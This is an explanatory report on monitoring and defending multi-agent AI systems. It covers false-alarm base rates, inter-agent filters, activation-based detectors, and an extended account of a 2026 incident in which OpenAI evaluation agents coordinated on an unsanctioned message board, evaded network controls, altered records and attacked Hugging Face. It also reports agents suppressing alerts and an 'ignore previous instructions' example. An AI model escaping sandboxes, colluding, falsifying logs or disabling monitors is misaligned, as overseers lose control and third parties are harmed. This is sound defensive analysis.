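The gain from more information is fairly clear, but the further gain from spelling out the consequence could be chance, since the plausible range includes no effect. Reviewers who saw the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people would probably be less alert at work, where nearly all requests are harmless.

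### Caution where mistakes are permanent

If people can attend to only a few requests, it makes sense to save their attention for actions that nobody can undo. Shi and colleagues count irreversibility as one of three kinds of risk. Bhatia and Neuman would make it the main one, because it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. Salerno and colleagues found that people care whether they can undo an action, and suggest including this information in requests.

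Reversibility is a useful guide, but it isn't enough by itself. A $40,000 order deserves more attention than a $5 delivery fee, even though the company can cancel the order until the supplier ships it and the fee may be impossible to recover. Whether an action can be reversed also changes with time, so the software would need to know whether the pumps have left the warehouse. An easily reversed step can also make an irreversible one possible. For example, the company could have deleted the file of invoice rows at any time before the agent sent it, but it could not undo the sending.

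For actions that can be undone, Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the remedy to the permission. They borrow from sagas, a method database researchers published in 1987, which pairs each step of a long job with another step that compensates for it if something later fails. Existing agent systems keep these remedies in the overall plan, but another company's agent receives only the token and never sees the plan. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a token allowing an agent to reserve money should also include instructions for releasing it.

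One objection is that recovery belongs with task planning, not with permissions. Bhatia and Neuman reply that whoever grants the power to incur a cost should also grant the power to reverse it. Other problems are harder. The right to cancel an order is itself a permission that an attacker could misuse. Every agent in the chain has to learn that the job has failed, and a simple retry is unsafe because the agent may write a slightly different request the second time. It is also unclear which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the remedy. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that no token can recover the deposit in the rental example.

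They worry that if recovery spares developers nearly all the consequences of mistakes, developers may let agents guess more often in order to bother users less, while other people bear the harm from failures. The idea comes from research on whether safety measures such as seat belts lead people to take more risks, a question that is still disputed. Some of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did pay less attention to requests when the agent ran in an isolated environment. But they were users, not developers, and paying less attention may be reasonable when less can go wrong.

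To keep developers careful, Bhatia and Neuman want every reversal to count permanently against the agent that caused it. They compare this with aviation, where safety programmes record near misses. But those programmes often protect people from punishment for mistakes they report themselves, because otherwise fewer would report them. A permanent penalty could encourage developers to hide failures or avoid the undo step.

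## Can monitors tell malicious messages from ordinary ones?

If a doctored invoice leads the finance agent to overpay an approved supplier, the payment can pass every permission check. To catch such a payment, the company needs a person, rule or model to monitor what agents send and do. In experiments, monitors catch many attacks. But nearly all traffic between agents is harmless, so a monitor that wrongly flags only 1% of it can still raise more false alarms than anyone has time to investigate.

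### What to record

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can be fully compromised while the signs of trouble companies already watch for, such as slow responses or crashed programs, are absent. The paper describes two more useful kinds of record. One covers the agents' prompts, messages, tool calls and outputs. The other covers the programs that started on the agents' computers, the files they read or changed, and the network connections they made. Comparing the two can reveal a problem that neither shows alone. If the reading sub-agent reports that it only summarised an invoice, but its computer also contacted an unknown address, somebody should investigate.

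For the pump payment in the earlier example, a useful log would hold at least these details about the message that led to it:

| What to record | Entry for the pump payment | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Finance agent, the copy started at 8:50 | To know which copy to stop |
| Recipient | Payment sub-agent | To find out who else received a bad instruction |
| Delegation chain | Employee, purchasing agent, finance agent, payment sub-agent | To see who authorised the payment |
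| Content | The request to pay $11,800, with a link to the invoice behind it | To see whether the request began with an outsider |
| Resulting action | Payment made at 9:23, with the enforcement point's decision | To know whether the message did any harm |

To keep agents from altering the log, software outside the model should write the entries and send them to a separate machine. The company can also make tampering visible by linking each entry to the one before:

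hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each log entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it, so if an intruder edits an old entry, its fingerprint and every later one change. The company only needs to keep a recent fingerprint somewhere safe to notice the change. BlockA2A, a system described in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), ties its logs to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. That might suit companies that do not trust each other to keep the record, but for traffic inside one company, it is simpler to keep the fingerprint on a separate server. Neither method reveals a message that nobody logged, so it helps to send all traffic through a gateway that records it.

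### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as "raise an alert if an invoice gives a different bank account from the one on file". Rules run quickly and need little compute, and staff can see why one raised an alert. They work well if someone can describe a bad message in advance.

Rules about patterns of behaviour are less reliable. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that plant false material in an agent's memory to steal data. The detector looks at the order of an agent's operations, such as recalling a stored fact and then sending a message. The researchers first measured false alarms in sessions where someone had poisoned the memory but no data had leaked. They later ran 4,160 sessions without any attack, using 13 models, and the detector raised a false alarm in 41.2%.

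The false alarms occur because an agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to a colleague performs the same operations as one that looks up a secret and emails it to a thief. Only the address differs, and the detector ignored addresses by design. The false alarm rate also varied with the model. In 200 sessions with a fourteenth model, the agent never recalled a fact before sending a message, so it set off no false alarms. A monitor may therefore behave very differently after a company switches to a new model.

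### A filter between agents

Rules can also limit what agents can say to each other. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the travel-planning filters described earlier. A later version of that work uses two filters, one for incoming messages and one for the user's data, and tests them on more kinds of task.

The message filter turns an outside agent's message into a form with fixed fields. Suppose a hotel's agent writes that a room costs about 145 euros a night, is nearly gone, and should be booked at once. A language model picks out the details that fit the form, such as the room type and price. Ordinary software then checks that the room type is on a list and that the price is a number, and deletes anything the form does not allow. The urgency disappears because the form has no field for it. Names cannot come from a fixed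 list, so the software replaces them with labels, and the assistant sees a hotel named "ignore previous instructions" only as "hotel_3".

An attacker might still fool the model that fills in the form, but the model's output has to pass the software check, which does not use a model.

The data filter makes details in the user's personal records less precise before the assistant sees them. A home address becomes "the Paris area", and an exact age becomes "adult". The filter never receives the outside agent's messages, so the agent cannot use them to make it reveal more.

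A language model wrote the rules for both filters from sample conversations. The samples for the message filter were all harmless, so that the form would not include fields that only an attacker would use. The samples for the data filter also included attacks, because its rules had to separate acceptable sharing from unacceptable sharing.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters against 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. Privacy attacks were attempts to obtain personal data the task did not need, and security attacks were attempts to make the assistant do something the user did not want. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in travel planning.

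| Filters in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data filter only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Message filter only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% could be due to chance. Averaged over all three kinds of task, the two filters together cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%, and that of security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%. The assistants' plans were usually at least as good as before, perhaps because the assistants had less irrelevant text to deal with.

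This approach avoids much of the problem of false alarms because the filter treats every message the same way and does not have to decide which ones are malicious. Its drawback is that it can remove something useful, though this seems to have been uncommon in these tests.

About three quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded got the assistant to accept something the user did not need, mostly in insurance. Unnecessary add-ons and false prices are both valid entries on the form. Abdelnabi and colleagues admit that the filter may even make a false offer harder to spot, because it removes pushy language, which can be a warning sign.

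The method also works only for tasks that fit on a form. The purchasing agent could use a form to receive quotations, which mostly consist of part numbers, prices and dates. It would be much harder to design a form for an argument about whether a batch of pumps was faulty. The researchers expect the same difficulty with programming and other open-ended work.

### A model that reads the messages

For messages that do not fit on a form, a company can have another model read them and flag the suspicious ones. *AEP* (2026) added a small safety model to groups of agents that worked together on coding tasks. The model gave each message a risk score:

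risk = 1 − P(safe)

P(safe) is the probability the model assigned to the message being safe. The researchers set the alarm thresholds so that at most 1% of harmless messages in a trial set would trigger them. Then they introduced malicious agents that returned plausible but wrong answers. At the heavier of two attack levels, a group that used A2A lost its entire task score without the monitor and half of it with the monitor. In a group whose agents broadcast their messages, the monitor reduced the loss only from 35% to 30%. In both groups, agents contacted the malicious agents just as often as before.

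These modest gains make sense because a safety model is meant to detect messages that seem dangerous, and a wrong answer in a polite message doesn't seem dangerous. Catching it requires enough knowledge of the task to check the answer.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing defences on the same tasks. One of its monitors judges each action separately, and another, called a guardian agent, also remembers what happened earlier. In some tests, a small model, GPT-5 Nano, monitored a more capable one, GPT-5.4. On a set of coding tasks, the two monitors lowered a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points. But they gave no measurable protection when agents colluded, and none of the four kinds of defence in the study worked against every threat.

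The 60-point drop is encouraging, especially if a cheap model can supervise a stronger one. But the attacks used fixed texts. A real attacker could see what failed and try something else, so the monitors would probably do worse in practice. Agents may also disguise what they tell each other.

### Odd patterns in the network

Some monitors map the connections between agents, with agents as points and messages as lines, and look for an agent that does not fit. For instance, the warehouse agent might normally write to two other agents but suddenly send nearly identical messages to twelve. *SAIGuard* (2026) compared its own method with six others of this general kind. One, G-Safeguard, learns from labelled examples of harmful agents. Another, TAM, needs no labels and flags agents whose messages have little in common with those of their neighbours.

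An unusual agent may be innocent, though. A new supplier's agent will look odd because it is new. And if most of the agents around an honest one are compromised, the honest one may stand out.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, tested several network methods and reported their results as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged agents that really were compromised, and recall is the share of compromised agents that the method flagged:

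F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The network methods scored 0.72 out of 1 when agents worked in rounds, each waiting for the others. The score fell to 0.38 when agents worked at their own pace, as many real ones do. Messages then arrive late and out of order, so the network no longer looks like the one the methods learned from.

Xu and colleagues' own method scored 0.94 and 0.93 in the same two settings. It looks inside the model at its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a response. The researchers averaged these numbers over harmless runs to get a typical pattern, μ. For each new response with pattern h, they calculated:

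distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The cosine is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction, so a larger distance means that the agent's current pattern is less like its usual one. The method raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. It does not depend on the order of messages or on how suspicious they sound, which may explain why it did better. But a company can use it only with access to the model's internal workings, which it would not have for the supplier's agent or for most commercial models rented over the internet.

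Tests like these can make a monitor look more practical than it is. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the monitor always labelled the three most unusual agents as attackers. This is a fair way to compare methods in an experiment that contains attackers, but in a company where no agent is compromised, the monitor would wrongly flag three agents every time.

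A related problem is that the F1 score depends on how common attackers are. Xu and colleagues tested groups in which up to 40% of agents were attacking. If 30 of 100 agents were compromised and precision and recall were both 0.94, the monitor would catch about 28 of the 30 and wrongly accuse about two of the other 70, a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. In a company with 1,000 agents, only one of them compromised, the same rate would produce about 26 false alarms for one real case.

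### Ten real cases among 10,000 alerts

The problem is worse for individual messages. Suppose a company's agents exchange a million messages a day and ten of them are malicious. The monitor detects 99% of malicious messages and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. In a day, it produces:

real cases flagged = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real, even though the monitor is right 99% of the time. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Spending five minutes on each alert would take 834 hours a day, which is work for more than 100 people. Staff would more likely stop reading the alerts, just as users of coding agents approve requests without looking. To make half the alerts real without missing more attacks, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

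A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table's figures hold if the second check also detects 99% of the real cases it sees.

| | Real cases left | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real | Staff time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 834 hours |
| A second check that clears 99% of the false alarms | 9.8 | 100 | 9% | 9 hours |
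| A second check that clears half of the false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% | 417 hours |

The middle row assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. As with agents that vote, two similar language models may well make the same mistakes, which would put the company closer to the bottom row. The second check works better if it uses different evidence. If the first check flags the wording of an invoice, the second might look up whether the company ever ordered the parts.

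The second check handles only about 10,000 messages instead of a million, so it can be slower and more expensive. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) arranges its checks this way. The first layer can allow an action, block it or pass it on. The second can allow it or pass it on, and a language model judges only the actions that remain. *SentinelAgent* (2025) uses a model to look for suspicious behaviour in the network of agents, and people then review the results to reduce false alerts.

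The drawback is that an attack has to get past only one of the checks. A second check that recognised 80% of the real cases would leave about eight of the original ten, and the other two would go unreported.

There is little public data on whether ten in a million is realistic. Anthropic has reported that during its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or fewer than 100 in a million. These were not attacks, because the model was trying to finish the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. The figure also includes only what Anthropic's monitoring caught. But even with 100 real cases in a million, the monitor in the example would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

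A company could also monitor whole tasks. Suppose the million messages belong to 50,000 tasks. A monitor that read each task from beginning to end, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would raise about 500 false alarms a day and have more context for each decision. But it might not flag an attack until after the payment had gone through.

If the monitor in the example blocked every message it flagged, it would block 10,000 ordinary messages a day. It would be more sensible to let most flagged messages through and delay only those that would lead to a large payment or another irreversible action.

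### When agents do the monitoring

Instead of adding a separate monitor, a company could tell all its agents to watch for suspicious messages. False alarms would then be refusals, such as the warehouse agent ignoring a legitimate but unusual request.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to make the group damage the laboratory. Agents could spread the instruction by passing it on in their own words. The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One was a general safety instruction, and the other, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each had a passive version, in which agents only had to refuse, and an active version, in which they also worked to stop the malicious instruction from spreading.

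They ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, using five OpenAI models. In a separate experiment, they gave agents requests that were strange but harmless and counted how many the agents accepted. These are the averages:

| Defence | Simulations in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
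| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions stopped more attacks but made the agents much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o went from accepting 92% of the harmless requests to 17%. The instructions did not help every model, since attacks with GPT-3.5 failed less often with the instructions than without them.

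The instructions tended to reduce cooperation, but on average the vaccines did not, so the paper's summary is too broad when it describes this as a tendency of the defences in general. The active vaccine also stopped the most attacks, although its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error. The experiment therefore shows that some defences greatly reduce cooperation, but not that all defences must.

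The study is also limited because it covered only one imaginary laboratory, simple attacks and models that are long out of date. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to accept odd requests is an imperfect measure of teamwork. A good colleague should sometimes question such requests.

Later work supports the view that some defences reduce performance more than others. Abdelnabi and colleagues' filters stopped most attacks with little or no loss of quality. Hagag and colleagues, however, found trade-offs between security and performance, and found that how well a defence works depends partly on how the group of agents is organised. Xu and colleagues compared two responses to a compromised agent. With methods that cut the agent off from the group, the group completed only 83% of its tasks, possibly because the other agents needed that agent's work. Xu and colleagues instead adjusted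 the agent's activations to bring them closer to the normal pattern. The group then completed 97% of its tasks, and only 3% of attacks succeeded.

### Supervising a thousand agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic supervised a much larger team of 1,000 agents, which wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999. They shared notes and claimed tasks through a database, and finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

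Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the database and the shared files. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. This included the agents' notes to each other, because they used commands to write them to the database. A separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions, but not in real time. Martin and colleagues wrote that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

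This division of work is sensible. The classifier can stop a harmful command, but it has to be quick because an agent is waiting for its answer. The other monitor can take longer and consider more evidence, but it may find a problem only after the damage is done, though the sandbox limits that damage.

Still, the task was unusually easy to supervise. The agents did not deal with outsiders or need private data, and a computer could check their proof. The purchasing agent has to exchange messages with strangers, and no program can check whether it got a good deal. The experiment suggests that a company can check every action of a very large team of agents and still get useful work from it, at least if the team has no reason to contact anyone else.

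People could not have done this checking themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and that agents may soon send each other more messages than people do. If that happens, software will have to read most of the messages, and people will see only what it selects.

### The cost to privacy

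A log of all the agents' messages could contain very personal information as well as business secrets. The assistants in Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests had access to health records, bank details, government identity numbers and calendars, as a real personal assistant might.

Network methods don't necessarily avoid this problem. A company can record who wrote to whom without keeping the messages, but several of the methods in *SAIGuard*'s comparison also use what the messages say. Even a list of contacts can be revealing, as with the personal agent that contacted a clinic, a lender and a divorce lawyer in the same week.

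The company can reduce the amount of personal data that enters the messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues' data filter does this by keeping some data from the agent, so that data cannot end up in the log of the agent's messages. But the filter treats each detail separately, and a combination of vague details can still identify someone. For example, only one family in a region may have a certain allergy, a wheelchair user and a particular holiday budget.

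Software can also read the messages without showing them to staff. The company could encrypt the stored messages and let investigators open only those connected with an alert. But with 10,000 false alarms a day, investigators would still see many innocent messages, so reducing false alarms also protects privacy.

Monitors could also read fewer messages in full. *MESA* (2026) offers a way to find the channels where a bad message would do the most harm. The researchers run a task normally, then rerun it once for each channel, replacing that channel's messages with plausible but false information, and compare the results. A company could read the most important channels in full and record only the sender, recipient and time for the rest.

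A company that monitored only the channels that most affect a task would leave gaps, because a channel that hardly affects the task may still be a good way to smuggle out data. An attacker who learned which channels the company ignored would use those. The company could make this riskier for the attacker by also reading a random sample of messages from the other channels.

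## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about monitoring?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the agents instead found an unsanctioned channel, a way to communicate that their operators had not provided or approved. Some used it to organise a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May but learned of the break-in only a week after it ended.

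The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

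In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon found a shortcut to the hidden data, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

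### Two months of warnings

Monitoring can fail at three stages, and in this incident it failed at all of them. Nobody may notice a problem (detection), someone may notice it but misjudge what it means (interpretation), or the news may not reach a person who can act on it (escalation).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | What mainly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response that it has described | Escalation |
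| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Staff traced the scan to an evaluation but let the run continue | Interpretation |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and staff found an administrator account that agents had created | Rebuilt the service, made partial fixes and resumed evaluations on 7 July | Escalation |
| 8 to 13 July | Nothing that led it to the attack | Evaluations continued | Detection |
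| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests from internal accounts | Began stopping the evaluations that day | Speed of response |

The first message on the board appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. The request hardly looks like the start of an attack, and the team that noticed the board two weeks later may not have thought it was urgent. OpenAI has not said whom the team told. The company conceded in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report it published the same day says only that they "could have".

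Detection worked on 27 June, when staff correctly connected the network scan to an ExploitGym run and even to the message board. But the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. They may have reasoned that a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. However, agents were not authorised to scan OpenAI's own network as part of the test, and the day before, agents had gained administrator access to an internal service, which they kept until 5 July.

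The July alert came after the agents had overloaded this service until it stopped working. Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they knew about and told the software's maker. They also removed a credential that many agents had shared by design. That credential alone had let agents set up the first message board without breaking into anything, so an ordinary permission check would not have stopped them.

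Rebuilding the service also accidentally erased the board. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although staff had linked the June alert to it eight days earlier. They therefore treated the problem mainly as a flaw in one piece of software, although the agents' behavior was also a problem. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

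Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add monitoring at this point "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI had responded to the alert with real repairs, but Williams is right that the company knew which service the agents had attacked and had good reason to watch it closely after the restart.

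From 8 July, the main problem was that OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations. These monitors read the text a model writes as it works through a problem, and OpenAI already used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. Their absence mattered because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it.

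A smaller clue came on 9 July, when network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet and the agent then found a way around them. An agent that is supposed to be isolated has little reason to keep trying, so a blocked request can be a useful warning. OpenAI says its new controls will send alerts for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

None of the agents warned a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of these decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few agents refused to join the attack. Companies could give agents an easy way to report problems, but it is unclear whether these agents would have used it, since none looked for a way to report.

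### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face detected the attack without help from OpenAI. The agents gained access over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

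Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers, and recommended that other companies have one ready.

This is encouraging evidence for AI monitoring, but the detection came late. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several groups of machines. They also took credentials and copied private code. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

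When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the company did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert on 19 July came from a separate break-in, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems rather than Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more machines and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* noted that these included the monitoring tool's credentials. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with the system meant to detect it.

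On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of an internal OpenAI service and the outside account where the agents had kept their files. Each company had held part of the evidence. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

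If the agents had stopped after attacking Hugging Face, there might have been no alert on 19 July. OpenAI might then have taken much longer to discover that its agents were responsible, or Hugging Face might have had to trace them.

### When agents share a message board

An unsanctioned channel between agents makes monitoring harder because reviewing one agent's run at a time shows only part of the work. In this incident, one agent found working credentials, others found ways to use them, and hundreds more joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. That behaviour would be hard for a monitor to interpret under the assumption that each agent was pursuing only its own task.

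IANS recommended combining the logs of different runs to look for signs such as shared credentials and repeated probing. Suppose twenty purchasing agents working on unrelated orders all start writing to the same obscure folder. Each file might look harmless, but together they would be worth investigating. The company would first need to know which agents have a good reason to share files, or it would flag a lot of ordinary file sharing.

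The messages also influenced agents that had reservations. In one case described by OpenAI, an agent recognised that it should not harm real systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Neither agent had authority over Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

By 13 July, some agents had begun to sign their messages cryptographically to guard against impostors. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages and at least 19 agents that had posted public keys. The agents had devised a way to check who sent a message (authentication), but not what the sender was allowed to do (authorisation).

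Closing one channel solved the problem only briefly. The agents started a new board about a day after the evaluations resumed, and they also exchanged some information through outside services. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create such boards since at least May. Other companies' agents have reportedly created similar boards.

OpenAI thinks this tendency began when it trained agents to work together through an official tool, and that they carried the habit into tasks where the tool was unavailable. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Counting incidents alone would have shown little change while the problem got worse, so a monitor also needed to measure how serious each one was.

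The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions to fool the scoring program. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now wants two layers of network isolation around risky work, one at the sandbox and another around the larger group of machines. An agent that escaped the first would still have to get past the second. The company is also reducing internet access. Monitoring coverage previously varied between research environments, so OpenAI is introducing a baseline under which they all record the same basic information about accounts, network traffic and changes to important systems.

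It is also adding decoy tripwires. A tripwire might be a fake credential that no legitimate task requires, so any attempt to use it raises an alert. Tripwires should produce fewer false alarms than a model that scans for suspicious wording, although an agent exploring harmlessly could still set one off.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For the more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that will stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. New procedures will specify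 which teams must be involved, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

This rule could have forced staff to pause the run on 27 June, because the network scan was real and they could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and OpenAI might not have counted a network scan among them. Its planned list of escalation triggers does include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would help.

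OpenAI's two accounts do not give a false-alarm rate for the new monitors. If there were as many alerts as in the example of a million messages a day, staff could not investigate each one within 30 minutes, and pausing for every alert would stop research. Staff would then be under pressure to classify fewer alerts as serious.

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were using the new board about two and a half days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. But Wijk and colleagues did not assess the estimate. OpenAI had also studied the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the incident is not a fair test of them. And a page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, which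 did not happen in June.

Monitors also need protection from the agents they watch. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's attorney general noted a further problem, which OpenAI had reported in October. Agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

### How reliable are the accounts?

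Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined events between 26 June and 13 July, focusing on the last week. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so their figures for the scale of the incident are fairly reliable.

The researchers' conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain. The three of them had far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. The researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also could not question the research model that had driven most of the attack.

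OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any important omissions. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. Their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account of who saw each warning, and why those people did not act, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

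Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate and noted that the company's report left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues fill part of this gap with their finding that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw. The agents were therefore not simply following an order to succeed by any means.

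California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it then refused to provide full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

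A court has yet to decide these allegations. The warnings in May and June do suggest that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape from its test environment. It is less obvious that anyone would have predicted hundreds of agents working together to attack another company.

### What it means for ordinary companies

An ordinary company's agents would not usually work under the conditions of this incident. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking abilities. It also gave very persistent agents difficult or impossible tasks and a lot of time. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround its public models. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but they are a good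 reason not to estimate from the incident how often a customer's agents would attack infrastructure.

The unsanctioned communication began in May during a training task, not a hacking test. The agent that posted the first message could not get a file it needed. Something similar could easily happen with a purchasing agent that cannot open a price list. It might leave itself a note in a shared folder, and another agent might find the note and reply. This would probably be harmless, but the company would have a channel that nobody was monitoring.

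Stronger security controls would reduce the danger, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect these controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

Hugging Face's experience applies more directly to other companies, because the agents attacked systems it used to serve customers. Its monitoring detected a large and unfamiliar attack, but only after the agents had taken credentials and private data.

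The mistakes OpenAI's staff made on 27 June and 5 July could happen almost anywhere. An agent does something odd, someone finds a plausible explanation, and stopping the work would be expensive. IANS advised companies to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour count as an incident and, when one occurs, to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. A company could apply that rule to its purchasing agents without knowing whether an intruder, a faulty instruction or the agents themselves caused the behaviour.

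## How are new kinds of threat noticed and shared early?

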